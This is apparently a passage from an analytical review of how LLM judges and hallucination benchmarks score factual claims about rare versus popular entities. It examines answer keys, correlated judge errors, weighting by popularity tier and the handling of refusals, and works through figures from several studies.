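The most direct evidence on rare subjects comes from *CREATE*, which used the open model gpt-oss-120b as a judge, working from memory. The judge rejected a true claim about the musician Rick McPhail. On 346 human-labeled claims, it wrongly rejected 23% of the 274 true ones and wrongly accepted 6% of the 72 false ones. It would therefore report a hallucination rate of about 38% when the real rate was 21%, and nearly half of the claims it rejected were true. In one explanation, it wrote that there is "no public record" of a doctoral student whom the computer scientist Edmund Clarke had supervised. The rare entity in that claim was the student, since Clarke is a well-known Turing Award winner.

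Niche entities caused many of these errors, but *CREATE* gives no separate error rates for them. The direction of the errors also varies from judge to judge. FActScore's no-evidence checker, ChatGPT, accepted most of the unsupported claims. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), twelve judges that rated answers without a reference gave scores clustered near the top of the scale. So a judge that lacks the facts will grade answers about obscure subjects badly, but its scores could be too high or too low.

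*Do Before You Judge* offers a way to test the third step. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) records three yes-or-no facts about each question: whether the judge can answer it (G), whether it grades another model's answer correctly (J), and whether that answer is right (A). It then calculates the correlation between G and J with A held fixed:

r(G,J given A) = (r_GJ − r_GA × r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²))

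A value near 0 would mean that knowing the answer doesn't help the judge grade. Holding A fixed matters because, on easy questions, judges tend to know the answer and the answers they grade tend to be correct. Anyone with human-labeled answers about entities of known popularity could calculate this value separately for popular and rare entities.

There is better evidence that a reference answer can make up for a judge's missing knowledge on factual questions. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that models given the reference answer could accurately grade other answers to questions they had answered wrongly themselves. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the judge's balanced accuracy on the same 500 test pairs was 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with background information and 0.919 with the reference answer.

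*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* acknowledges that part of that last gain arose because the correct answers in the test repeated the reference, which made them very easy to approve. The judge wrongly rejected only 4.4% of them, but the balanced accuracy implies that it still accepted about 12% of the wrong answers. A key may also help less when many different answers are acceptable. In a separate test on summaries, a judge with a reference summary flagged more error-free sentences, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

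### Judges with a key on little-known facts

In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (August 2026), Pan, Lu and colleagues tested a judge on facts that few web pages mention. They searched documents that a standard quality filter would remove from training data, looking for pages that disagree about the same fact. After checking both versions against independent sources, they had 1,094 questions with more than one documented answer. Mother Teresa's birth date, for example, appears as both August 26 and August 27, 1910.

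The judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, received the list of documented answers and instructions to use no outside knowledge. It marked a response complete if the response gave all the listed answers, partial if it gave only some, and failed if it gave none or contradicted them. Three graduate annotators graded responses from four leading models by the same criteria. They agreed with the judge on 90% to 93% of verdicts, with kappas of 0.82 to 0.88. The judge was slightly more lenient than the annotators with all four models, marking an average of 40.7% of responses complete, compared with their 39.2%.

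This is good evidence that a judge with a complete key can grade answers about little-documented facts, but weaker evidence about rare entities, because many of the rare facts concern famous people, including Marilyn Monroe and Frederick Douglass. The judge's training data contains a lot about them, even if it seldom includes the less common version of a date.

The test also provides little evidence about false acceptance. On the full benchmark, the judge marked only 2% to 5% of these four models' responses as failed, so it had few entirely wrong answers to catch. Most of its verdicts depended on whether a response mentioned both versions or just one. Pan and colleagues didn't test the judge without the key. They also didn't report agreement by rarity, though they could still split the existing verdicts by the number of documents that support each answer, which they had already counted.

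*Inside-Out* (2025) gave a judge an answer key to grade short answers about entities, and checked the judge against 1,080 hand-labeled answers. On questions about who manufactures a product, the judge was right 99.76% of the time, but about one in eleven of the answers it approved was wrong. Nearly all of the answers it graded were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would also have scored well.

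The validation found no false rejections, but it could have missed many. In one set, it covered only 135 of 311,324 rejected answers, so up to about 2% of the rejections could still be wrong. That would be more than 6,000 correct answers, over twice as many as the roughly 2,757 that the judge rightly approved despite a difference in wording. When correct answers are scarce, as they often are for obscure subjects, a validation study needs far more labels to rule out false rejections.

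### Judges that overrule the key

An answer key helps only if the judge follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges by replacing correct answers in the key with wrong ones. If the correct answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, a random swap might replace him with Joyce John II, the answer to an unrelated question, while a plausible swap might use another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann.

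The judge then graded an answer naming Buffon and an answer naming the replacement, first with the original key and then with the swapped one. A judge that follows the key should approve only the answer that matches it. The table shows accuracy with random swaps on the PopQA questions about entities and on SciQ, which covers school science.

| Judge | PopQA, original key | PopQA, swapped key | SciQ, original key | SciQ, swapped key |
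|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.0 | 70.9 | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.2 | 85.7 | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 99.5 | 86.5 | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.7 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

GPT-4o lost 27 points on PopQA. The judges erred mostly by rejecting answers that matched the swapped key. If all of GPT-4o's errors were of this kind, it rejected 58% of the matching answers. On SciQ, Llama was right less than half the time.

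Lee, Hwang and colleagues conclude that greater model capacity doesn't solve the problem. In their own experiments, increasing size alone didn't solve it, but models that reason before answering mostly avoided it. GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. Asking GPT-4o, an older model, to reason step by step was less reliable. With random swaps, this reduced its loss on PopQA from 27 to 16 points but increased its loss on SciQ from 49 to 66.

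To test the effect of fame, the team used the names of the 50 most-viewed and 50 least-viewed people in PopQA as replacements. For example, Elizabeth II or the little-known Izumi Iimura might replace Buffon. Every judge lost more accuracy when the new name was famous, probably because a judge has strong evidence that Elizabeth II was not a goalkeeper and hardly any evidence about Iimura. Consistent with this, the loss almost disappeared when the wrong answer in the key was one the judge believed.

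Obscurity therefore reduces this one failure. The experiment varied the fame of the answer, not the fame of the question's subject, but the same reasoning suggests that a judge would follow an answer key more faithfully on a question about a minor river than on one about the Nile.

Following the key helps only when the key is right. Krumdick and colleagues saw a few cases in which a judge overruled a wrong reference and graded the answer correctly. A judge that had learned the correct length of the Chicago River could do the same for an error like the one in Wikidata's figure. It is much less likely to catch a similar error about a tributary that rarely appears in its training data. If it missed the error, it would reject correct answers and accept any that repeated the mistake.

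### Correct answers missing from the key

An answer key can contain no errors and still omit correct answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) measured this problem in EVOUNA, a collection of five systems' answers to general-knowledge questions. EVOUNA labels each answer by whether it agrees with a reference list. Annotators independently looked up the facts for a sample of 400 answers. They estimated that about 30% of the sampled answers EVOUNA had marked wrong were correct, while 4% of those it had marked right were wrong.

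Language models given only the reference lists made the same kind of mistake. One that gave yes-or-no verdicts rejected about 20% of the correct answers and accepted 3% of the wrong ones. The sample was stratified by EVOUNA's labels, so the rates could differ on an ordinary set of answers. Some references were out of date, and others left out acceptable alternatives.

Feng and colleagues' own grader, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches the reference unless it also contains a serious error. If the answer doesn't match, FactForm uses a short note drawn from Wikipedia, then the judge's own knowledge if the note doesn't settle the question. FactForm cut the average error rate on correct answers to 8% but raised it on wrong answers to 7%. Without the notes, the error rate on correct answers rose to nearly 12%.

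No one appears to have measured whether incomplete answer keys cause more judging errors for rare entities. Feng and colleagues didn't sort their questions by popularity, but they warn that the note is more often missing for topics Wikipedia covers thinly, so FactForm recovers fewer correct answers. Without the note, FactForm relies on the judge's memory, which is also likely to be poor for such topics.

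Incomplete answer keys could cause more correct answers to be marked wrong for rare entities than for famous ones, even if the keys for rare entities have fewer omissions. A celebrity has more nicknames, jobs and notable works than a parish priest, so a short key leaves out more of them. But a judge trained on text about the celebrity can recognize an omitted nickname as correct, while it may lack the information to tell that two names belong to the same priest.

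Sources can also disagree about a fact, as they do in all of Pan and colleagues' questions. A judge using a key that listed only one founding year for Grameen Bank would mark the other documented year wrong. But Pan and colleagues chose questions on which sources disagree, so their benchmark doesn't show how common such disagreements are or whether obscure subjects have more of them.

When an answer key omits a correct fact, grading rules can make a model more likely to lose credit for it if the person is obscure. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, the judge's strict limit on crediting facts from memory also applies to competition winners. If a model correctly names a mathematician's second employer and the key omits it, the judge could give credit for a famous mathematician but would not for a little-known competition winner.

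This rule keeps false acceptances low. When the researchers ran invented people and artifacts through the same process, the judge credited models with recognizing them at most 2% of the time. But the researchers did not run an equivalent test for false rejections, which would require people to check the answers the judge refused to credit.

In the study, models recognized gold medalists from the International Mathematical Olympiad 12% of the time and ordinary working researchers 40% of the time. The stricter rule may account for some of that difference. Judges from other model families ranked the groups in the same order, but this doesn't rule out an effect of the rule if they used the same keys and the same rule. Grading both groups by the stricter rule would show how much of the difference it explains.

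### Errors that the judge shares with the model

Without an answer key, a judge may approve a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports how often two models chose the same option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among the 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among the 349 models on another, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

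The study then treated one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The measured accuracy in this arrangement is

measured accuracy = P(both right) + s × P(both wrong)

where s is the chance that the two models give the same answer when both are wrong.

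Shared errors can distort measured accuracy more in the tail even if s doesn't change. For example, a hypothetical writer and judge might each be right about 90% of head questions and 40% of tail questions. Suppose both are right on 85% of head questions and both wrong on 5%, while in the tail those figures are 30% and 50%. With s = 0.6, the writer's measured accuracy is 88% in the head and 60% in the tail. The head figure is close to the writer's true accuracy, but the tail figure is 20 points too high because both models are wrong on the same question much more often there.

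A value of 0.6 is probably too high for open-ended questions, which have far more than three possible wrong answers. Two models guessing someone's birthplace could easily name different towns. They are more likely to agree on a nationality, which a person's name often suggests. If s were 0.1, the same judge would report 35% in the tail, five points too low, because it would also reject correct answers to questions it couldn't answer itself. A human audit would still be necessary. By Dorner and colleagues' limit, a judge that is no more accurate than the writer can at best halve the number of human labels required.

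Using a panel of several judges is a common remedy, but judges share errors with one another too. A standard formula converts a panel of k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the average correlation (ρ) between two judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Ignoring their shared errors would have made one system look significantly better than another in up to 28% of comparisons where the evidence didn't justify it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39, so its nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones.

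All nine of those judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Some of the 51 human labels may themselves be wrong, and a label that all nine judges disagree with is worth rechecking. For the rest, no voting rule could have recovered the right verdict.

None of these three studies separates rare subjects from popular ones, and the studies of little-known facts give mixed hints. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, models disagreed most about competition winners and obscure academics, which suggests that different models have learned about different people. Pan and colleagues also found that models' gaps only partly overlap. The best single model gave all the documented answers to 52% of questions, but at least one of 32 model configurations did so for 81%. A varied panel might therefore include a judge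 that knows the answer, but the others could outvote it.

On the remaining 19% of questions, no configuration gave every documented answer. Without a key, every configuration might wrongly reject the less common documented answer. Measuring s separately for head and tail entities, on open-ended questions, would show whether models share more of their errors about obscure subjects.

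## Benchmark scores by popularity, and the effect of sampling and refusals

Even if every verdict were right, a hallucination rate would still depend on which entities the benchmark includes, how it weights them, and how it scores refusals. These choices affect obscure entities most, because benchmark designers tend to leave them out and models tend to refuse questions about them.

### Lower scores for rare names

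WildHallucinations covers 7,919 entities, from Nigeria to the Jeyam Driving School. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues took the names from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with chatbots. According to a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, the conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and come from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. Zhao and Goyal's team asked 15 models, all now old, to write one paragraph about each entity, which produced 118,785 answers. Each entity therefore counts equally, no matter how many people asked about it.

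Zhao and colleagues sorted the entities into six groups by the perplexity of their names, a measure of rarity, and compared strict scores, which require every claim in an answer to pass. Models without web search scored much lower on rarer names, with the largest drops for Mixtral-8x22B and Claude 3 Opus. Scores fell less for models with search. In a second comparison, all eight models, including two with search, did worse on entities without a Wikipedia page.

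Some of this decline is surely real. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains that a model can't work out arbitrary, rarely mentioned facts, such as a pet's birthday, from patterns in text. But the strict score measures the size of the decline poorly, because it gives refusals and fabrications the same zero. A model that sensibly declined to discuss unfamiliar names would also score lower on rarer entities. Claude 3 Opus, which had one of the largest drops, refused 16% of all requests.

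Refusals matter less for GPT-4o, which had one of the two largest drops on entities without a Wikipedia page but refused only 4.5% of requests. Even if all of those refusals were about entities without a page, it still answered more than 90% of the requests about them.

The strict score also magnifies small changes in how often the checker rejects true claims. Ordinary precision would be easier to interpret, but Zhao and colleagues report it by subject area, not by rarity. Their figures do show that rejected claims cluster in some answers. On a shared set of entities, GPT-4o had a precision of 95.1% and a strict score of 39.7%. If claims had been rejected independently, at roughly 27 claims per answer, only about 26% of answers would have passed. The paper doesn't show whether the answers that failed are mostly about rare entities.

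### A model that scores lower on well-known subjects

*Beyond Questions* found the opposite pattern for a newer model. In June 2026, it tested three models on 200 entities from each of three popularity tiers, with popularity measured by number of Wikidata statements. It measured recall (the share of facts in the evidence that the model's answer covers) as well as precision.

| Model | Precision, under 20 statements | Precision, 20–49 | Precision, 50 or more | Recall, under 20 | Recall, 20–49 | Recall, 50 or more |
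|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

GPT-5.4 covered more of the known facts about popular subjects, but the checker approved a smaller share of its claims (lower precision). Precision was estimated from samples of 500 claims per tier, so the true drop in precision could be from about 1 to 13 points.

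The checker reaches its verdicts as follows:

1. The model under test lists what it knows as short statements with a subject, a relation and an object.
2. The evidence consists of the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents, which a program cuts into passages of at most 500 characters.
3. The program selects the ten passages that best match each statement.
4. A judge decides whether the passages support the statement, contradict it or leave it open. If the passages conflict, the judge must call the statement "neutral".

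Neutral statements count against precision, which could lower precision more for popular subjects. In a test on 100 entities, *Beyond Questions* found that 20 web documents contained only 41% of the information in 200. The paper doesn't split this figure by popularity, but 20 documents may cover nearly everything online about a minor subject and only a small part of what exists about a famous one. True but little-known facts about famous subjects would then be more likely to be judged neutral.

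A modest difference of this kind would be enough to produce the gap in the table. Suppose GPT-5.4's true precision were 0.90 in every tier and the checker never accepted a false claim. If the checker wrongly rejected 23% of true claims in the least popular tier and 31% in the most popular, measured precision would be 0.69 and 0.62, as in the table.

The request could also cause the pattern. It tells the model that there may be 50 to 100 or more facts for very popular subjects, but only 5 or 10 for less popular ones. To fill the longer list, a model has to include facts it is less sure of. In a separate experiment on a general sample of entities, lowering these numbers to 5–10 and 1 raised GPT-5.4's precision from 0.55 to 0.66, a bigger change than the one between popularity tiers. If the request is the cause, the lower precision scores would be accurate, but they would reflect how much the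 model was asked to write rather than how much it knows.

Refusals may also help keep GPT-5.4's precision high on obscure subjects. The request tells models to return an empty list if they don't know the subject, and an empty list has no effect on precision. When *Beyond Questions* tested models on 100 invented entities, such as the Valdora Strait, GPT-5.4 made up facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek for 43 and Llama for 91.

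The checker alone is unlikely to explain all the results, because DeepSeek's precision rose by 11 points with popularity, on the same entities and with the same evidence. If the checker is harsher on popular subjects, the true rise is larger. DeepSeek also wrote an average of 45 statements about each invented entity it described, compared with GPT-5.4's 10. Writing at length without information would lower its precision most on obscure subjects.

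Llama 4 Scout was the judge in this experiment and also one of the three models tested. For their later main experiments, the researchers compared seven other judges and chose Gemma 4 26B, which agreed with people on 83% of verdicts. They don't report checking Llama 4 Scout's verdicts in a similar way, or measuring how any judge's accuracy varied with entity popularity.

Counting GPT-5.4's neutral and contradicted statements separately for each popularity tier would help explain why more of its statements about popular subjects are unsupported. In the main experiments, 28% of its statements were neutral and 5% were contradicted. If the extra unsupported statements about popular subjects are nearly all neutral, incomplete evidence is a likely cause. Rechecking them against 200 documents instead of 20 would show how many are true.

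### Three rates from one set of river scores

When a benchmark combines popularity tiers into one score, the result depends on how much weight each tier gets. In RiDiC, GPT-5's single-page scores for rivers are 0.74 for the head, 0.63 for the torso and 0.50 for the tail, so different weights can produce quite different overall scores.

Because each of Braslavski and colleagues' tiers accounts for a third of all pageviews, weighting by pageviews means taking a simple average:

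(0.74 + 0.63 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.62

This is a hallucination rate of 38%. The dataset itself contains 81 head rivers, 200 from the torso and 719 from the tail, which gives

(81 × 0.74 + 200 × 0.63 + 719 × 0.50) / 1,000 = 0.55

or a rate of about 45%. If every river with an English Wikipedia page counted equally, the tail would dominate. There are 40,914 such pages, and only 81 belong to the head. The paper doesn't give the size of the torso, but if it has 1,000 rivers, the result is

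(81 × 0.74 + 1,000 × 0.63 + 39,833 × 0.50) / 40,914 = 0.50

and the rate is about 50%. With 4,000 rivers in the torso, it would still be 49%.

The 38% figure estimates how often GPT-5's claims would fail the check if people asked about each river as often as they look it up on Wikipedia. The 50% figure describes the model's knowledge of rivers in general. The dataset's mix of rivers matches neither case, because Braslavski and colleagues chose it to include enough rivers from each tier. That mix is sensible for comparing tiers, but it makes the combined figure hard to interpret.

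The choice of evidence also affects these rates. Adding search results narrowed the gap between famous and obscure rivers, and the same three calculations then give about 40%, 45% and 47%.

Pageviews are an imperfect guide to what people ask chatbots. They leave out subjects without a page, which make up 52% of the entities in WildHallucinations. Samples of real conversations avoid that problem but have other biases. OpenAI found that rates of undesirable behaviors estimated from WildChat differed from those in actual ChatGPT traffic by a factor of about three on average. An error of that size would be much larger than the difference between 38% and 50%.

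### Entities that never reach the score

Benchmarks leave out the subjects that are hardest to check. Zhao and colleagues dropped entities whose web pages were all missing, paywalled or behind a login, and had GPT-4o remove names with more than one meaning. When they inspected 100 of the remaining entities by hand, all were unambiguous and had relevant pages. This filtering makes the scores more trustworthy for the entities that are left, but the benchmark shows little about how its checker would handle entities that share a name.

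RiDiC excludes stubs, which make up more than half of the English river articles. The 50% rate above therefore applies to all river articles only if GPT-5 writes as accurately about rivers with stub articles as about the better-documented rivers in the tail. It is probably less accurate about rivers with stubs, so the true rate is probably higher. Braslavski and colleagues acknowledge that their filter favors popular entities.

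*Beyond Questions* selects entities even more strictly. Each must have a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten Wikidata statements, and a language model must also judge it informative, unambiguous and suitable for testing. Even the entities in the least popular tier are therefore fairly well documented, which may be another reason why GPT-5.4's precision is no lower there.

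Zhao and colleagues don't report how many entities they removed, so the effect on their scores is unknown. GPT-4o's hallucination rate on the entities it answered was 7.7%. If the removed entities had made up a tenth of the full set, and half of what GPT-4o wrote about them was false, the true rate would be about 12%, so excluding them makes the rate too low. Including them under the usual rule would make it too high, at 17%, because a checker with no evidence would reject every claim about them. If benchmarks published the number of entities they removed, readers could at least estimate how much the exclusions might matter.

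### Refusals

Like FActScore, WildHallucinations averages precision over only the requests a model answers. By this measure, Claude 3 Haiku ranked first among the 15 models, with 93.4% compared with 92.3% for GPT-4o. But Haiku refused 27% of requests, more than any other model.

For a fairer comparison, Zhao and colleagues rescored the five leading models on the 5,891 entities that all of them had answered. GPT-4o now led with 95.1%, and Haiku had 93.7%. The table omits one of the five, Gemini 1.5 Pro, because its published response rate and number of claims per answer are identical to Llama-3-70B's, which looks like a copying error.

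| Model | Requests answered | Precision on all its answers | Precision on the shared entities | Implied precision on its other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72.6% | 93.4 | 93.7 | – |
| GPT-4o | 95.5% | 92.3 | 95.1 | 83 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84.2% | 92.1 | 93.4 | 82 |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.9% | 88.8 | 93.7 | 73 |

The last column follows from the others. GPT-4o answered about 7,562 requests, of which 1,671 were outside the shared set, so its precision on those was

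(7,562 × 92.33 − 5,891 × 95.1) / 1,671 = 82.6

GPT-4o's hallucination rate was about 17% on entities that at least one other leading model had declined to discuss and 5% on the rest. GPT-3.5's rates were 27% and 6%. Models evidently tend to refuse on subjects where the models that do answer make more mistakes. Those subjects may also have less evidence online, so some of the difference could come from the checker rejecting true claims. Zhao and colleagues don't report refusals by rarity.

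(The count of 5,891 can't be exactly right, because Haiku's response rate means that it answered only about 5,750 requests. A small correction would hardly change the results.)

The way a benchmark detects refusals can also affect scores on obscure subjects more than scores on well-known ones. Zhao and colleagues read 100 answers from each model and compiled a list of phrases that signal a refusal. Their program counts any answer containing "isn't a widely" as a refusal. An answer that says someone isn't a widely known figure and then gives several accurate facts therefore gets no credit for them. Such a warning would make little sense in an answer about a well-known subject such as Nigeria.

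Neither of the benchmark's two measures handles refusals well. Ordinary precision excludes them, which favors Haiku. The strict score counts them as failures, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 led all other models on it by about six points. Reporting the shares of right, wrong and refused answers separately would let readers decide how heavily to penalize refusals.

### Hallucination rates published in 2026

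Many newer benchmarks do count refusals, but a rate that includes them can be confusing too. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes one of the most widely quoted rates. Its benchmark comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The current version asks 3,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models must answer without tools, and a grader model compares their answers with an answer key. The rate is

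hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This formula measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It excludes correct answers, so a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%.

In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Argon as the model with the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. This rate is the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones) of 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of questions incorrectly, which is about 69% of the 32% it did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, which implies that it answered about 59% of questions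 correctly and 5% incorrectly. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but a much larger share of its other responses were wrong answers.

This hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all questions. On an earlier version of the test, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, so it gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news article that reports these figures, incorrectly defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. Under that definition, the model's correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142%.

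The formula can hide how much more often a model gives wrong answers about rare entities. Suppose a model knows the answer to 90% of questions about famous subjects and 20% of questions about obscure ones, and gives a wrong answer half the time when it doesn't know. Its hallucination rate is 50% for both groups, but it gives wrong answers to 5% of all questions about famous subjects and 40% of all questions about obscure ones.

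Artificial Analysis breaks down its net scores by field and programming language, but not by popularity. An AI agent wrote the original questions from academic and industry sources, and the benchmark's designers chose topics for their economic relevance, so the share of obscure subjects is unknown. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores. Removing a question that a model had answered correctly doesn't change the model's hallucination rate, so that rate is less sensitive to the number of easy questions.

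The grader can also affect the results. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models in August, scores on the affected tests rose slightly. The company doesn't appear to have published a comparison of its grader's verdicts with human verdicts by entity popularity.

Developers' own reports raise similar questions. One of the tests in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview comes close to a test of rare subjects. It uses Google's ECLeKTic questions, which come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the report, the model answered 12.1% of these questions incorrectly and 55.2% with "unsure". If the remaining 32.7% were correct, the same results give three different rates:

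| Divide the incorrect answers by | Rate |
|---|---|
| All questions | 12% |
| Questions without a correct answer | 18% |
| Questions the model tried to answer | 27% |

The 18% follows Artificial Analysis' formula, except for that formula's treatment of partial answers. The 27% excludes refusals, as FActScore does. These questions aren't all about obscure subjects in the ordinary sense, since a subject with an article in just one language may be well known to the people who speak it.

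A model's rate can also change because it refuses more or less often, even if it has learned nothing new. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score was slightly lower.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests the model on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI measures how often the new model's response contains any error, and how often it repeats the one the user flagged. It reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations likely to produce hallucinations.

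The section on hallucinations doesn't describe what evidence the grader uses, how refusals count or how common obscure subjects are. OpenAI's first measure is also an all-or-nothing score, so a few false rejections could raise it considerably.

The effect of relying on user reports is hard to predict. People can flag only the errors they notice, and someone who asks about an unfamiliar village is unlikely to spot an invented detail. But people who ask about their own employer or hometown may know more about it than they could find on any website. The selection could also favor the new model. If some of the flagged answers came from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI chose those conversations because Sol had failed on them, so an equally accurate model with different weaknesses would tend to do better on the same set.
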